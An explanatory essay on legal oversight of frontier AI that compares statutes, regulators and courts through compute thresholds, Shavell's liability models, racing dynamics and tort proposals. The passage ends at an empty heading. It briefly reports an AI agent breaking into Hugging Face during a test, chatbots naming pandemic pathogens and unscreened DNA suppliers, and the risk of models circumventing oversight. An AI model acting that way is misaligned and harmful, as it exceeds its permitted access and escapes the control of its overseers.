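# Whether advanced AI needs oversight by legislatures and courts

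## What legal oversight of AI means and which bodies carry it out

Legal oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the supervision of AI systems, and of the companies that build them, through statutes, regulators and courts. Most of the current dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and frontier developers, the few companies that train them. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Scherer, 2016) found a handful of state laws on self-driving vehicles and drones, and virtually no court standards on who is legally responsible for harm that an AI system causes. Since then, the European Union (EU), California and New York have passed laws that cover frontier models, and members of Congress have introduced several bills. These laws and bills mostly use old legal tools, which are easier to understand when applied to a simpler product.

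### The law of a defective ladder

Suppose a company sells a stepladder whose rungs snap under a heavy user. A legislature can act before anyone falls by passing a safety statute that requires every ladder to hold a certain weight. The statute gives a regulator, an agency with engineers on its staff, the job of writing the test and enforcing it. An agency inspector loads a sample of ladders at the factory until they break. If they break below the required weight, the agency fines the maker or orders a recall.

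If the inspector misses the fault and a customer falls and breaks her hip, she can sue the maker for damages. If the court finds that the ladder was defective and that the defect caused the fall, it orders the maker to pay. A court can also issue an injunction, an order to do something or to stop doing it, if the maker keeps selling the same ladder. A maker who ignores the order faces penalties for contempt of court.

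The statute and the inspection are regulation in advance (*ex ante*), because the duties apply before any harm occurs. The damages suit is liability after harm (*ex post*), but it also has some effect beforehand, since a maker who expects to pay for injuries has a reason to build stronger rungs. An injunction does not fit neatly into either category. Courts will sometimes grant one before anyone has fallen if the claimant shows that harm is likely enough, but somebody has to bring the case, and the judge rules only on that maker's ladder.

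Regulation in advance can be light or heavy. A disclosure duty requires a company to publish or report information, such as a product's load limit or a count of injuries, but does not restrict the product itself. In a third-party audit, an outside body examines the company's safety practices and reports on them. Licensing is much heavier because the law forbids an activity until an authority permits it. Licensing has serious advocates for AI, including Rep. Pramila Jayapal. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) describes her proposal, under which AI companies would need a public charter to operate, much as national banks do, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release.

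Regulators must also obey the law. If the agency recalls a ladder that the statute does not cover, or skips a hearing that the statute requires, the maker can ask a court to cancel the recall. In this process, called judicial review, a court examines whether a government body acted within its legal powers. The judge does not normally repeat the agency's engineering analysis.

In the United States, federal law can displace state law, which lawyers call preemption. If Congress requires ladders to hold 100 kilograms, a state can require 130 only if Congress meant its figure as a floor rather than a ceiling. Drafts of the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill on frontier AI, differ on this question. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the July 2026 version would have barred states from adding new duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting,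 while an outline that one of the bill's sponsors released in November would keep the more protective state laws.

### What each institution does well and badly

Scherer's article is still a useful guide to the division of labour between legislatures, agencies and courts, because it compares their competence. Legislatures have the best claim to settle questions of value, such as how much risk the public should bear, since voters elect their members. They are weak on technical detail because legislators learn about a new technology mostly from committee hearings and lobbyists. Scherer would have them set the goals and leave the substance of the rules to an agency, which can hire specialists and act before harm occurs. He considers courts best at allocating responsibility after harm has happened.

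He is right to hedge these claims. Courts and legislatures can also call experts. Agencies and legislatures can act early, though it is doubtful how often they do. Money buys influence in all three, through lobbying in legislatures and agencies and through better lawyers and more expert witnesses in court. His proposal uses all three bodies. A legislature would set the scheme's purposes, an agency would certify AI systems, and courts would hear injury claims, applying limited liability to certified systems and strict liability (the maker pays even if it took care) to the rest. Oversight by regulators and oversight by courts can therefore be parts of a single design.

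Scherer also saw why AI might be hard to regulate before it causes harm. People can develop it in scattered places with little physical infrastructure, and outsiders may be unable to detect a harmful feature in the finished system. He still expected large, visible corporations to lead, particularly if computing power turned out to be crucial. It has been crucial for the most advanced systems, and lawmakers now use it to decide whom their rules cover.

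### How laws pick out a frontier model

Training an AI model means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, through a very large number of calculations. Engineers count these calculations in floating-point operations and call the total the model's training compute. A chip that performs a thousand trillion operations a second would take more than 3,000 years to perform 10²⁶ operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), while ten thousand such chips would take about four months.

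Lawmakers care about a model's capability, which nobody can measure before the model exists, but a developer can estimate compute before training begins. The preamble to the EU's AI Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, therefore treats compute as one of several approximations of capability. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's edition, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. According to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission's guidelines set a lower threshold of 10²³ operations, among other conditions, for a model to count as general-purpose.

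American lawmakers have mostly chosen a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and added a test of company size. California did so in Senate Bill 53, reproduced in AGORA's public archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York's RAISE Act uses the same thresholds for both, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The July version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts development spending as well as revenue. The AI Kill Switch Act, another federal bill, uses the cost of computing instead of the number of operations.

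| Law or bill | Training line | Money test |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (systemic risk) | more than 10²⁵ operations | none |
| California SB 53 | more than 10²⁶ operations | for a "large" developer: revenue above $500 million in the previous year |
| New York RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | more than 10²⁶ operations | for a "large" developer: annual revenue above $500 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill, July 2026 version) | more than 10²⁶ operations | over three years, "large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending; "very large": above $5 billion and at least $10 billion |
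| AI Kill Switch Act (bill) | computing cost above $100 million | at least $500 million earned from the system in the previous year |

Both the EU and California count the later stages of training, such as fine-tuning, towards the total, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by splitting the work into steps. The European Commission can also designate a model that falls short of 10²⁵ operations if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, taking into account the criteria in Annex XIII of the AI Act, which include the number of parameters and the size of the data set. California's definition has no such provision, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is outside the law however capable it may be.

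That matters because algorithms improve, and a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today may need fewer in two years. The AI Act requires the Commission to amend its thresholds when necessary. In California, the Department of Technology must review the definitions every year from January 2027, but it can only recommend that the legislature change them. The July text of the FRONTIER Act lets a Commerce Department official raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. The official could therefore exempt weaker models, but could not extend the rules to models that reach dangerous capabilities with less computation.

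The money tests have another purpose, sparing small companies, and their figures are political choices. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that, to meet opponents' concerns, the sponsors of SB 53 raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York first defined large developers by compute and then copied California's revenue test.

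Revenue is also a poor sign of danger, because a laboratory can train a frontier model on investors' money and sell nothing. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the FRONTIER Act, makes this its main complaint against an earlier federal draft. It treats the new bill as having fixed the problem, since basic transparency and incident-reporting duties now apply above the compute threshold regardless of revenue. The fix looks partial, however, because a developer counts as "large", and so must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit, only if it has both $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in spending. A laboratory that had spent $10 billion and earned nothing would have only the basic duties. Under California's law, the same laboratory, if it also released nothing, would have to do little beyond reporting critical safety incidents.

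### Training, internal use and release

Product law can wait until a ladder is sold, because a ladder that never leaves the factory endangers few people outside it. With a frontier model, law can act at three separate points. The first is training, when the model is created and somebody could steal its weights. The second is often internal use, when the developer's own staff and software use the model for tasks such as writing code or researching the next model. The third is release, when customers or the public get access, which may happen months later or never.

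Rules that apply only once a model is released don't cover its earlier use inside the company. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) traces this problem to assumptions carried over from product markets, mainly that risk comes from external use and that duties should begin at market entry. A released model has a release date and a fixed version that regulators can examine, but a model in internal use may change continuously, and outsiders have little sign that it exists.

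It is uncertain how far the EU's AI Act applies to models used inside a company. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* notes that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls its application to internal use one of the most challenging questions about the law. California's legislature addressed internal use explicitly. Under its law, a company becomes a frontier developer when it starts a large enough training run. A large frontier developer must then have a plan for catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight, and must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its risk assessments, by default every three months. It must also publish a transparency report when it releases a model.

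The AI Kill Switch Act shows how easily a drafter can define a bill's scope too narrowly, since it would probably not have covered the breach that preceded it. Its sponsors introduced it two days after OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent built on its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The bill covers systems that a company offers to others, and incidents outside structured testing. Broadband Breakfast points out that the breach began inside a test, with a model OpenAI had not released.

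### Whether, who and how strongly

People who argue about AI law tend to treat three separate questions as one. The first is whether binding law is needed, or whether company promises and the general law of damages are enough. The second is whether an existing agency, a new agency, licensed private auditors or the courts should apply any new law. The third is how strong that institution's powers should be. They could range from receiving reports, to carrying out inspections, to a halt power, which is the legal authority to suspend a model's training, release or internal use.

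California has binding law, but the powers behind it are fairly modest. Developers must publish and report, and face civil penalties if they do not, but nobody has to approve a model before its release. The three leading bills in Congress would all put a new regulator in the Commerce Department (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*), but their sponsors disagree about how strong it should be. The MONITOR Act would require approval before every release of an advanced model, while the FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards.

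Evidence that binding law is needed may not settle which institution should enforce it or what powers that institution should have. If companies have broken their safety promises, that is a reason for binding law, but it does not show that an agency would do better than a court, still less that the agency should be able to stop a training run. Similarly, a regulator's poor record in another industry may be an argument for a different institution or weaker powers, but not necessarily for leaving the matter to the companies.

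As of December 2026, the United States has no binding federal statute for frontier models. It has only an accord between President Trump and six technology executives, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary. The EU and California have binding rules, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Several bills are pending in Congress, but lawmakers have not agreed on their core provisions. Plaintiffs are asking courts for damages and for orders to stop frontier development.

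## The theoretical case for rules set in advance

The threat of damages makes a company careful only if it expects to pay them. The economic case for regulation in advance concerns situations where it does not. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, examined these situations in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), with dams, drugs and nuclear plants in mind. He compared liability with regulation on four points: whether the company or the government knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm in full, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

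### Shavell's model

Shavell put the first three points into mathematical form in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), which came out in a journal a year later as *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984). A company spends an amount x on care. The more it spends, the lower the probability p(x) of an accident, which would cause harm h. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises spending and expected harm together:

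x + p(x) × h

A company that faces only the threat of damages does a different sum. Its victims sue with probability q, and a court cannot collect more than the company's assets, y. The company therefore minimises

x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. If victims always sue and the company can always pay, the two sums are identical, and the company takes exactly the right amount of care without any regulator. If either condition fails, it takes too little.

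A regulator can order care directly, so it does not depend on lawsuits or on the company's wealth. But in the model it cannot see how dangerous each company is, so it has to set one standard for all of them. The best such standard is one that suits a company of average risk. Safer companies then spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little.

In Shavell's numerical example, whether liability or regulation works better depends on companies' assets and their chance of being sued. Accidents cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm, depending on the company. Liability alone works better than regulation alone when companies have $80,000 in assets and face a 90% chance of a lawsuit, and also when they have $70,000 and face a 65% chance. Regulation works better when they have $60,000 and face a 50% chance.

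Combining regulation with liability in the courts is often better than using either alone, and the regulator can set a lower standard when liability is stronger. In this example, a regulator acting alone would require each company to spend $86.12 on care. When liability is at its strongest, the regulator can lower that figure to $70, because most companies will spend more anyway for fear of damages. When liability is at its weakest, the threat of damages adds nothing, and the best standard is again $86.12.

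The model assumes that the regulator knows how risks vary across the industry and how far each dollar spent on care reduces them, though not the risk each company poses. This assumption favors regulators, because nobody has such figures for frontier AI.

### The four points applied to a frontier developer

The strongest argument for relying on courts is that developers know more about the risks of their models than officials do. A frontier developer built the model, holds the test results and employs the people best able to interpret them. Scherer observes that the researchers developing a young technology may be the only people able to judge its risks, and that private employers can outbid an agency for them. Under liability, the company that employs those researchers decides how much care to take, so the decision doesn't depend on a less informed official.

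This advantage has limits. Shavell extends his model to a case in which the regulator knows something about the danger that the companies do not. If companies underestimate the risk, the threat of damages will lead them to take too little care. For instance, AI developers could all misjudge how criminals will use a new capability, while a government that receives incident reports from every company might know better. There are also few enough frontier developers that an agency could study each one, which makes the single crude standard in Shavell's model less of a handicap.

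Administrative cost also favours courts, which act only after harm occurs, whereas inspectors must be paid in safe years too. In Shavell's extreme case, where proper care prevents every accident, liability costs nothing to administer but regulation still costs something. This matters little for frontier AI if the possible harm is very large. An agency that cost $1 billion a year would pay for itself if it cut the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth of a percentage point.

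The risk that victims will not sue is mostly a reason to set rules in advance. They may not sue when harm is hard to trace, takes years to appear or falls on so many people that none has enough at stake. Several AI harms fit this description. The victim of a cyberattack may never learn that the attacker used an AI model, let alone which one, and a fraud that takes $40 from each of a million people gives none of them much reason to hire a lawyer. Lawsuits are more likely after a single visible disaster, since many people would want to sue and the source might be obvious.

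Rules set in advance are also favoured when those who cause harm may be unable to pay for it, and more strongly the larger the harm. Shavell thought that societies had, very roughly, made a sensible choice between courts and regulation. They leave it to courts when someone fells a tree onto a neighbour's garage, because the tree's owner knows the danger best and can usually pay. They regulate explosives and nuclear power, where the harm could exceed everything the owner has. Frontier AI is hard to place because the company knows the danger best, as the tree's owner does, but the worst harm seems more like that from a nuclear plant.

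### A trillion-dollar harm and a $50 billion company

Lawyers call a defendant judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains how this affects decisions made before any accident happens. Someone with $30,000 treats the prospect of owing $100,000 exactly like that of owing $30,000, because they would lose $30,000 either way. An electric utility with $100 million in assets might likewise spend too little on the safety of a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

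The same reasoning applies to a frontier developer. In an example with invented numbers, a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its model has a 2% chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution costing $2 billion a year would cut that chance to 1%.

The precaution spares society $10 billion a year in expected harm (one percentage point of $1 trillion), five times its $2 billion cost. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so it declines the precaution, which would save it only $0.5 billion (one percentage point of $50 billion).

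| Expected yearly cost (illustrative) | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| To society | $20 billion | $12 billion |
| To the developer under strict liability | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| To the developer under negligence | $1 billion | $2 billion |

The last row shows a less obvious result from Shavell's paper, that a negligence rule can give a developer more reason to take precautions than strict liability does. Under negligence, a company owes damages only if it failed to take proper care. If a court would treat the $2 billion precaution as proper care, the developer escapes liability altogether by taking it, whereas under strict liability the precaution only makes a payout less likely. The developer still declines here, but by a smaller margin. It would take the precaution once it had $100 billion to lose under negligence, compared with $200 billion under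 strict liability.

The developer may have far more than $50 billion to lose, because shareholders would lose the value of their shares after a catastrophe even if no court collected it. Some executives would also care about the victims. But a richer company still underspends on precautions until it has as much to lose as the public does. With $200 billion at stake, the developer would just about buy this precaution but would refuse it at $3 billion, though society would gain from it at any price below $10 billion.

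Voluntary insurance does not solve the problem. At a fair price, full cover for the trillion-dollar harm would cost the developer $20 billion a year, but 95% of that premium would cover losses the developer would never bear without insurance. Shavell concludes that companies in this position may rationally buy little or no cover.

### Why a willing company may still not slow down

Some developers might want to take the precaution anyway, but if it means six more months of testing, a rival that skips it can release first and win the customers and investors. The public then gains little from the careful company's extra testing, because the rival's less thoroughly tested model is in use regardless. A company in this position could sincerely support a law that requires everyone to do the testing while declining to do it alone.

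Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman formally modeled this argument in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a technical report of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. In the model, several teams race to build the first transformative AI. Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its speed is its capability minus its safety level, and the fastest team wins. The probability that the winner's AI is safe equals the winner's safety level. If the AI is unsafe, disaster follows and every team gets nothing. If it is safe, the winner gets 1 and the losers get less, depending on the teams' "enmity", which is how much they dislike the idea of each other winning.

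Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by 0.2. If enmity is total, so that losing is as bad as disaster, the trailing team will drop its safety level to zero if it must to win. The highest safety level at which the leader still wins is then 0.2, which leaves an 80% chance of disaster. If each team instead values a rival's safe win half as much as its own, the leader can raise its safety level to 0.4 and still win. The trailing team would have to go below 0.2 to overtake it, and does at least as well by letting the leader win.

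In the model, danger rises with enmity between teams and can rise with the number of teams. It also tends to rise as teams learn more about one another's capabilities. If that holds in practice, it matters whether a transparency law requires developers to publish what their models can do or only to report it to a regulator.

Suppose that the law in the two-team example forbids any safety level below 0.8. The trailing team can no longer undercut the leader, so the leader can raise its own level to 1 without falling behind. The rule thus lets a willing leader be safer than the law requires.

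All this depends on the rule binding both teams. If it binds only the leader, the trailing team wins with a safety level just under 0.6. The chance of disaster is then about 40%, lower than with no rule, but the leader loses the race, which is what opponents of unilateral regulation fear. Scherer worried that companies would move their AI work abroad to escape intrusive rules. That looks harder now that frontier training needs huge computing facilities, but a national law still does not bind a rival that is already abroad.

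The model pessimistically assumes that one team takes everything, each unit of safety requires giving up a full unit of speed, and nobody can correct a mistake afterwards. In reality, developers share a market, and some safety work makes a product more reliable and so easier to sell. The model shows how competition could override developers' good intentions, but not how often it does. The race argument also does not settle whether an agency or a court should apply the rule, since the law of damages binds domestic rivals too. It does suggest that capped damages will deter even less when the prize for winning is enormous.

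### The liability-first reply

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, agrees that developers do not bear the full risk they create, and he wants stronger liability to make them bear it. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), he replies to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who see tort law (the law of compensation for wrongful harm) mostly as a way to fill gaps until proper regulation arrives. According to Harvard Law School's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk* (2026), his framework combines strict liability, compulsory insurance that rises with a model's dangerous capabilities, and punitive damages for uninsurable risks.

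The argument for strict liability starts from existing law. Weil's *Your AI Breaks It?* points out that someone who blasts dynamite or keeps a tiger must pay for the injuries that result, however careful they were, because courts regard these activities as abnormally dangerous. He would treat frontier AI development in much the same way. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he objects that current law requires victims to prove negligence. That could be very difficult when experts disagree about what a careful developer would have done.

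The complaint is fair, but Shavell's result shows that when a company cannot pay for the harm it might cause, strict liability alone gives it less reason to take a given precaution than a well-run negligence rule does. The negligence rule works in the example only because the court knows that the $2 billion precaution is the right one. If courts cannot know that, strict liability may still be the better choice, but it needs another measure alongside it to deal with catastrophe.

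In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil accepts that most of the expected harm from AI lies in catastrophes after which compensation would not be feasible. He would therefore add punitive damages, which a court awards on top of compensation, to make developers pay before such a catastrophe happens. When a model causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the developer would pay for that harm and also for the catastrophe it risked.

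The illustrative developer's assets would cover $50 billion of a trillion-dollar catastrophe, leaving $950 billion uncovered. Suppose that for every catastrophe, the same flaw causes 100 smaller accidents that each do $100 million of harm. A court could then add $9.5 billion to the damages for each accident. At two accidents a year, the expected bill is $19 billion. The precaution would halve that bill, which gives the developer a strong reason to spend $2 billion on it. The developer might also decide that the model is not worth running, which Shavell would count as a success if the model's risks outweigh its benefits.

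The scheme depends heavily on the number of smaller accidents. If they are no more frequent than catastrophes, then even with awards that took everything the developer owned, the precaution would save it only another $0.5 billion in expected costs, and it would again decline to take it. A near miss that harms nobody does not normally give anyone a claim for damages. The awards would also be hard to defend under current American law, because they would be 95 times the compensation, and the Supreme Court indicated in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional.

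Weil also concedes that companies might learn to eliminate small accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. A developer could train a model to avoid embarrassing errors and leave the deeper flaw in place, and the public would lose the warnings that small accidents provide. He would therefore allow punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest ways of preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. This is sensible, but a judge or jury would have to decide which safety measures work against a catastrophe that has never happened. Scherer thought courts were poorly suited to such technical questions.

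Compulsory insurance would give the developer a reason to take the precaution before any accident. If the law required it to buy full cover at a fair price, taking the precaution would cut its premium from $20 billion to $10 billion, so it would do so. However, the insurer has to be able to observe the precaution. Shavell points out that insurers can easily check whether a company has installed a safety device, but may struggle to judge how well it trains its operators. An AI insurer could probably check how a developer stores its model's weights, but would find it much harder to price the risk that the model will behave unsafely in situations nobody has tested. No private insurer could pay out $1 trillion, either. Nuclear power ran into the limits of private insurance long ago, and Congress responded by capping operators' liability.

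Liability can therefore do a good deal about harms that come with warnings and that a company or its insurer can pay for, but much less about a catastrophe that arrives without smaller accidents first. Compulsory insurance is also a rule set in advance. A legislature has to require it, somebody has to measure the dangerous capabilities that determine how much cover a developer needs, and somebody has to stop a developer that trains without it. Weil's proposal would still need something like a regulator, though perhaps one with a narrower job.

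### Certification backed by liability

Scherer would combine an agency with the courts to address weaknesses in each. Courts have strong powers to make a company hand over documents, but a trial examines only the product feature that caused one injury. Plaintiffs' lawyers pick cases for the likely payout, which may lead them to self-driving cars even when the greater public danger is elsewhere. Each side can also find an expert with a doctorate to support it. Juries tend to overrate unfamiliar hazards, so courts may treat a new technology too harshly as well as act too late.

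An agency can investigate on its own initiative and weigh a technology's benefits along with its risks. But it is slow. A U.S. federal agency has to prepare an analysis, get White House approval and invite public comment before it can issue a rule, and by then the product may have caused harm or become obsolete. Scherer adds that an agency is flexible mainly while legislators are designing it, because the statute that creates it fixes much of how it works. The legislature can correct a bad design through budgets and hearings, or take the agency's powers back.

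His proposed Artificial Intelligence Development Act is designed to use the agency's expertise without giving it the power to ban anything. A developer that wants certification would test its system under the agency's rules and hand over the complete source code and the results. The agency would then run its own tests. Victims of a certified system would have to prove negligence. Uncertified systems would be subject to strict liability, and their victims could recover their full losses from any company in the chain of development and sale. If the companies behind a certified system could not pay, a public fund would make up the difference.

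Scherer also proposed that companies testing a system before certification would not face strict liability if they followed the agency's rules. Those rules might keep the system off networked computers or limit its computing power. This would give developers a reason to be careful with an unfinished system and give the agency evidence to judge it.

For ordinary harms the design is attractive, since it rewards companies for submitting to expert review and still lets victims sue. For catastrophic harms it has the weakness Shavell identified. The reward for certification is lower liability, but the developer in the example expects to pay only $1 billion a year for the catastrophe it might cause. If the agency required the $2 billion precaution for certification, the developer would do better to stay uncertified, unless its everyday liabilities or its customers made certification worthwhile.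 The public fund would help victims after a bankruptcy but would not make the developer more careful.

When Scherer wrote, systems that resist human control were largely speculative, and he did not base his proposal on them. But he said that if they proved to be more than a theoretical possibility, action in advance would be necessary to keep them under control or aligned with the public interest. Voluntary certification does not guarantee such action, because developers can refuse it.

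## The theoretical case against regulating early

A compulsory scheme would cover developers that turn down voluntary certification, but legislators would have to write it while they still know little about the danger. Critics doubt legislators can do this well. Some also expect early rules to protect the biggest AI companies from competition, and others fear the government that would enforce the rules more than they fear the technology.

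### The Collingridge dilemma and the value of waiting

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, wrote in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is young enough to control, nobody knows enough about its harmful effects to justify controlling it. Once the effects are apparent, control has become "costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For instance, nobody in 1900 could have foreseen the smog and traffic that cars would cause by 1960, when whole suburbs depended on them.

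The International Center for Law & Economics, an American think tank, argues that the same uncertainty is a reason for regulators to wait. Waiting produces information, and economists call the value of that information option value.

In an example with invented numbers, a rule would cost developers $3 billion a year. There is an even chance that the danger is real and the rule would prevent $8 billion of harm a year. Otherwise, it would prevent nothing. After one year, everyone will know whether the danger is real.

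| Expected net benefit (illustrative) | First year | Second year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent rule now | $1 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |
| Wait a year, then decide | $0 | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Rule now that lapses after a year unless renewed | $1 billion | $2.5 billion | $3.5 billion |

Waiting beats the permanent rule because legislators can drop the idea if the danger turns out to be imaginary, but the temporary rule beats both. If the possible harm is $12 billion a year, even the permanent rule does better than waiting, by $6 billion to $4.5 billion. So the case for waiting is good when a rule would be hard to repeal and the harm in the meantime is modest, but weak when the harm could be catastrophic. It also assumes that regulators learn while they wait, which they may not if companies don't have to tell them anything.

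*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) points out that Collingridge never claimed the dilemma was insurmountable. Genus and Stirling list his remedies, which include keeping several technical options open and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. They argue that a society can change course more easily with many small units of production than with a few very large ones that depend on specialised, expensive infrastructure. Frontier AI, with its few developers and enormous data centres, is close to the less flexible arrangement, which is a reason to start regulating early, at least with measures that a legislature can undo.

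### Laws that arrive too late

The pacing problem is scholars' term for the structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technology. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) applies the term to generative AI, many of whose risks became apparent only after companies had deployed it widely. Brookings' *The three challenges of AI regulation*, a commentary from mid-2023, notes that OpenAI released GPT-4 only four months after ChatGPT. A federal agency can easily spend longer than that on a single rule. A test named in a statute may be obsolete by the time the law takes effect, and companies will then spend money on passing it anyway. Eric Schmidt, a former executive chairman of Google, thought that nobody in government could get AI oversight right and said he would rather have the companies define "reasonable boundaries" themselves.

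Brookings replies that platform companies have championed self-regulation for twenty years, and that this has led to invasions of privacy and online misinformation. It proposes that the law set broad expectations, such as a duty of care, and let a specialist agency revise the details. Broad duties stay useful longer than technical ones. A law against fraud can cover a scam that uses telephones and AI without mentioning either. But broad duties are also vaguer, so a company can't be sure what reasonable care with a new kind of model requires.

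Legislation is slow, which is also a reason to begin sooner. If Congress needs three years to pass a law and starts only after a disaster, the public will go without protection for another three years.

### Regulatory capture

The Chicago economist George Stigler made the classic argument, in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), that an industry as a rule acquires its regulation and benefits from it. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" there, although people now associate it with him. Stigler argued that companies can gain more from a barrier to new competitors than from a cash subsidy, because a subsidy would attract new competitors to share it. The Civil Aeronautics Board, for example, had not allowed any new trunk airline to start up since its creation in 1938. Each consumer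 loses only a little from such rules, and a small group of producers can organise more easily than consumers can. ProMarket (2021) traces that part of the theory to Mancur Olson.

Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railroads. Texas and Louisiana capped loads at 7,000 pounds for trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and at 14,000 for trucks that served only one and so did not compete with the trains. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks tended to be looser where farmers owned more trucks, where railroads carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with trucks, and where the roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. The link with road quality fits a public-interest explanation just as well, because heavy trucks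 damage poor roads.

The theory seems to apply to AI. In May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable AI systems. Brookings compares such a licence to a moat, because a challenger would need the licensing authority's approval before it could compete for customers. Rules that improve safety can also protect established companies. In Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), the economist Sam Peltzman observes that large companies bear the costs of drug and banking rules far more easily than small ones.

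However, Stigler "overclaims", according to an anniversary appraisal in ProMarket. Some of his own evidence goes against the idea that regulation always favours the biggest companies. When the government handed out oil import quotas in 1959, it gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily input and the largest 3.8%. AI companies also oppose some rules. Nine days after his Senate testimony, Altman said OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's planned law. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), industry, labor and civil-society groups opposed a draft federal bill from Reps. Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

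An industry could oppose a law to bargain for better terms, so its opposition does not refute Stigler. But his reasoning gives no particular support to having no rules, because a small, organised industry that can shape a law can also block one that the public wants.

### Rules that miss their target

Guha, Lawrence and colleagues warned in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) that hurried proposals "may distract, fail, or backfire". Their longer article, *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (2024), examines disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. All four can show what they call regulatory mismatch, where a rule's objective, or the behaviour the rule produces, does not serve the value that motivated the rule.

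A duty to disclose which text is AI-generated needs a reliable watermark, and experts heavily disputed whether one existed. Registration helps only if its criteria track risk, which is hard to do by size because small models keep matching the performance of larger ones. Licensing requires a safety standard before anyone knows what people will use the model for. A car regulator can design a crash test around common accidents, but a general-purpose model has no typical use. The licensing authority would also have to decide which of a model's frequent updates need a new licence. Auditors lack agreed ways to measure qualities such as robustness, and they may depend for income on the companies they audit.

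The article's main example is biological weapons. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training spent an hour with chatbots, which suggested four potential pandemic pathogens and named DNA suppliers unlikely to screen orders. Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers on Wikipedia. They suggest that inspecting the laboratories that synthesise DNA might prevent more harm than restricting the models. Their comparison involved models from 2023, so it cannot show how much later models help. The right question for legislators is still how much a model adds to what a criminal could already find. A government could also regulate both the laboratories and the models.

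Their criticism leads them to support modest regulation rather than none. They recommend starting with reports of harmful incidents and then adding independent audits, supervised by a body like the one that oversees the auditors of public companies. They also advise against creating a single AI "superregulator", because at least eight federal agencies already have some authority over AI.

### Whether existing law is enough

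Much of what people fear from AI is already illegal. "There is no AI exemption to the laws on the books," Lina Khan said in 2023, when she chaired the Federal Trade Commission. Someone who clones a voice to swindle the speaker's relatives commits fraud, and an employer whose software discriminates can break employment law. Negligence and product-safety law may also apply to careless companies. *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), which discusses the work of the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, observes that AI mostly speeds up or transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover. On this view, a separate AI statute would duplicate existing duties and add new disputes about what counts as AI.

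This argument is persuasive for familiar harms with an identifiable culprit. It is less persuasive for the losses highlighted in Shavell's model, which are too large for the company to pay for or too hard for victims to trace. Fraud law applies to a swindler who uses a cloned voice, but not necessarily to the company whose model cloned it. General law also rarely requires a developer to tell the government about a dangerous capability before somebody misuses it.

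### Regulating use instead of development

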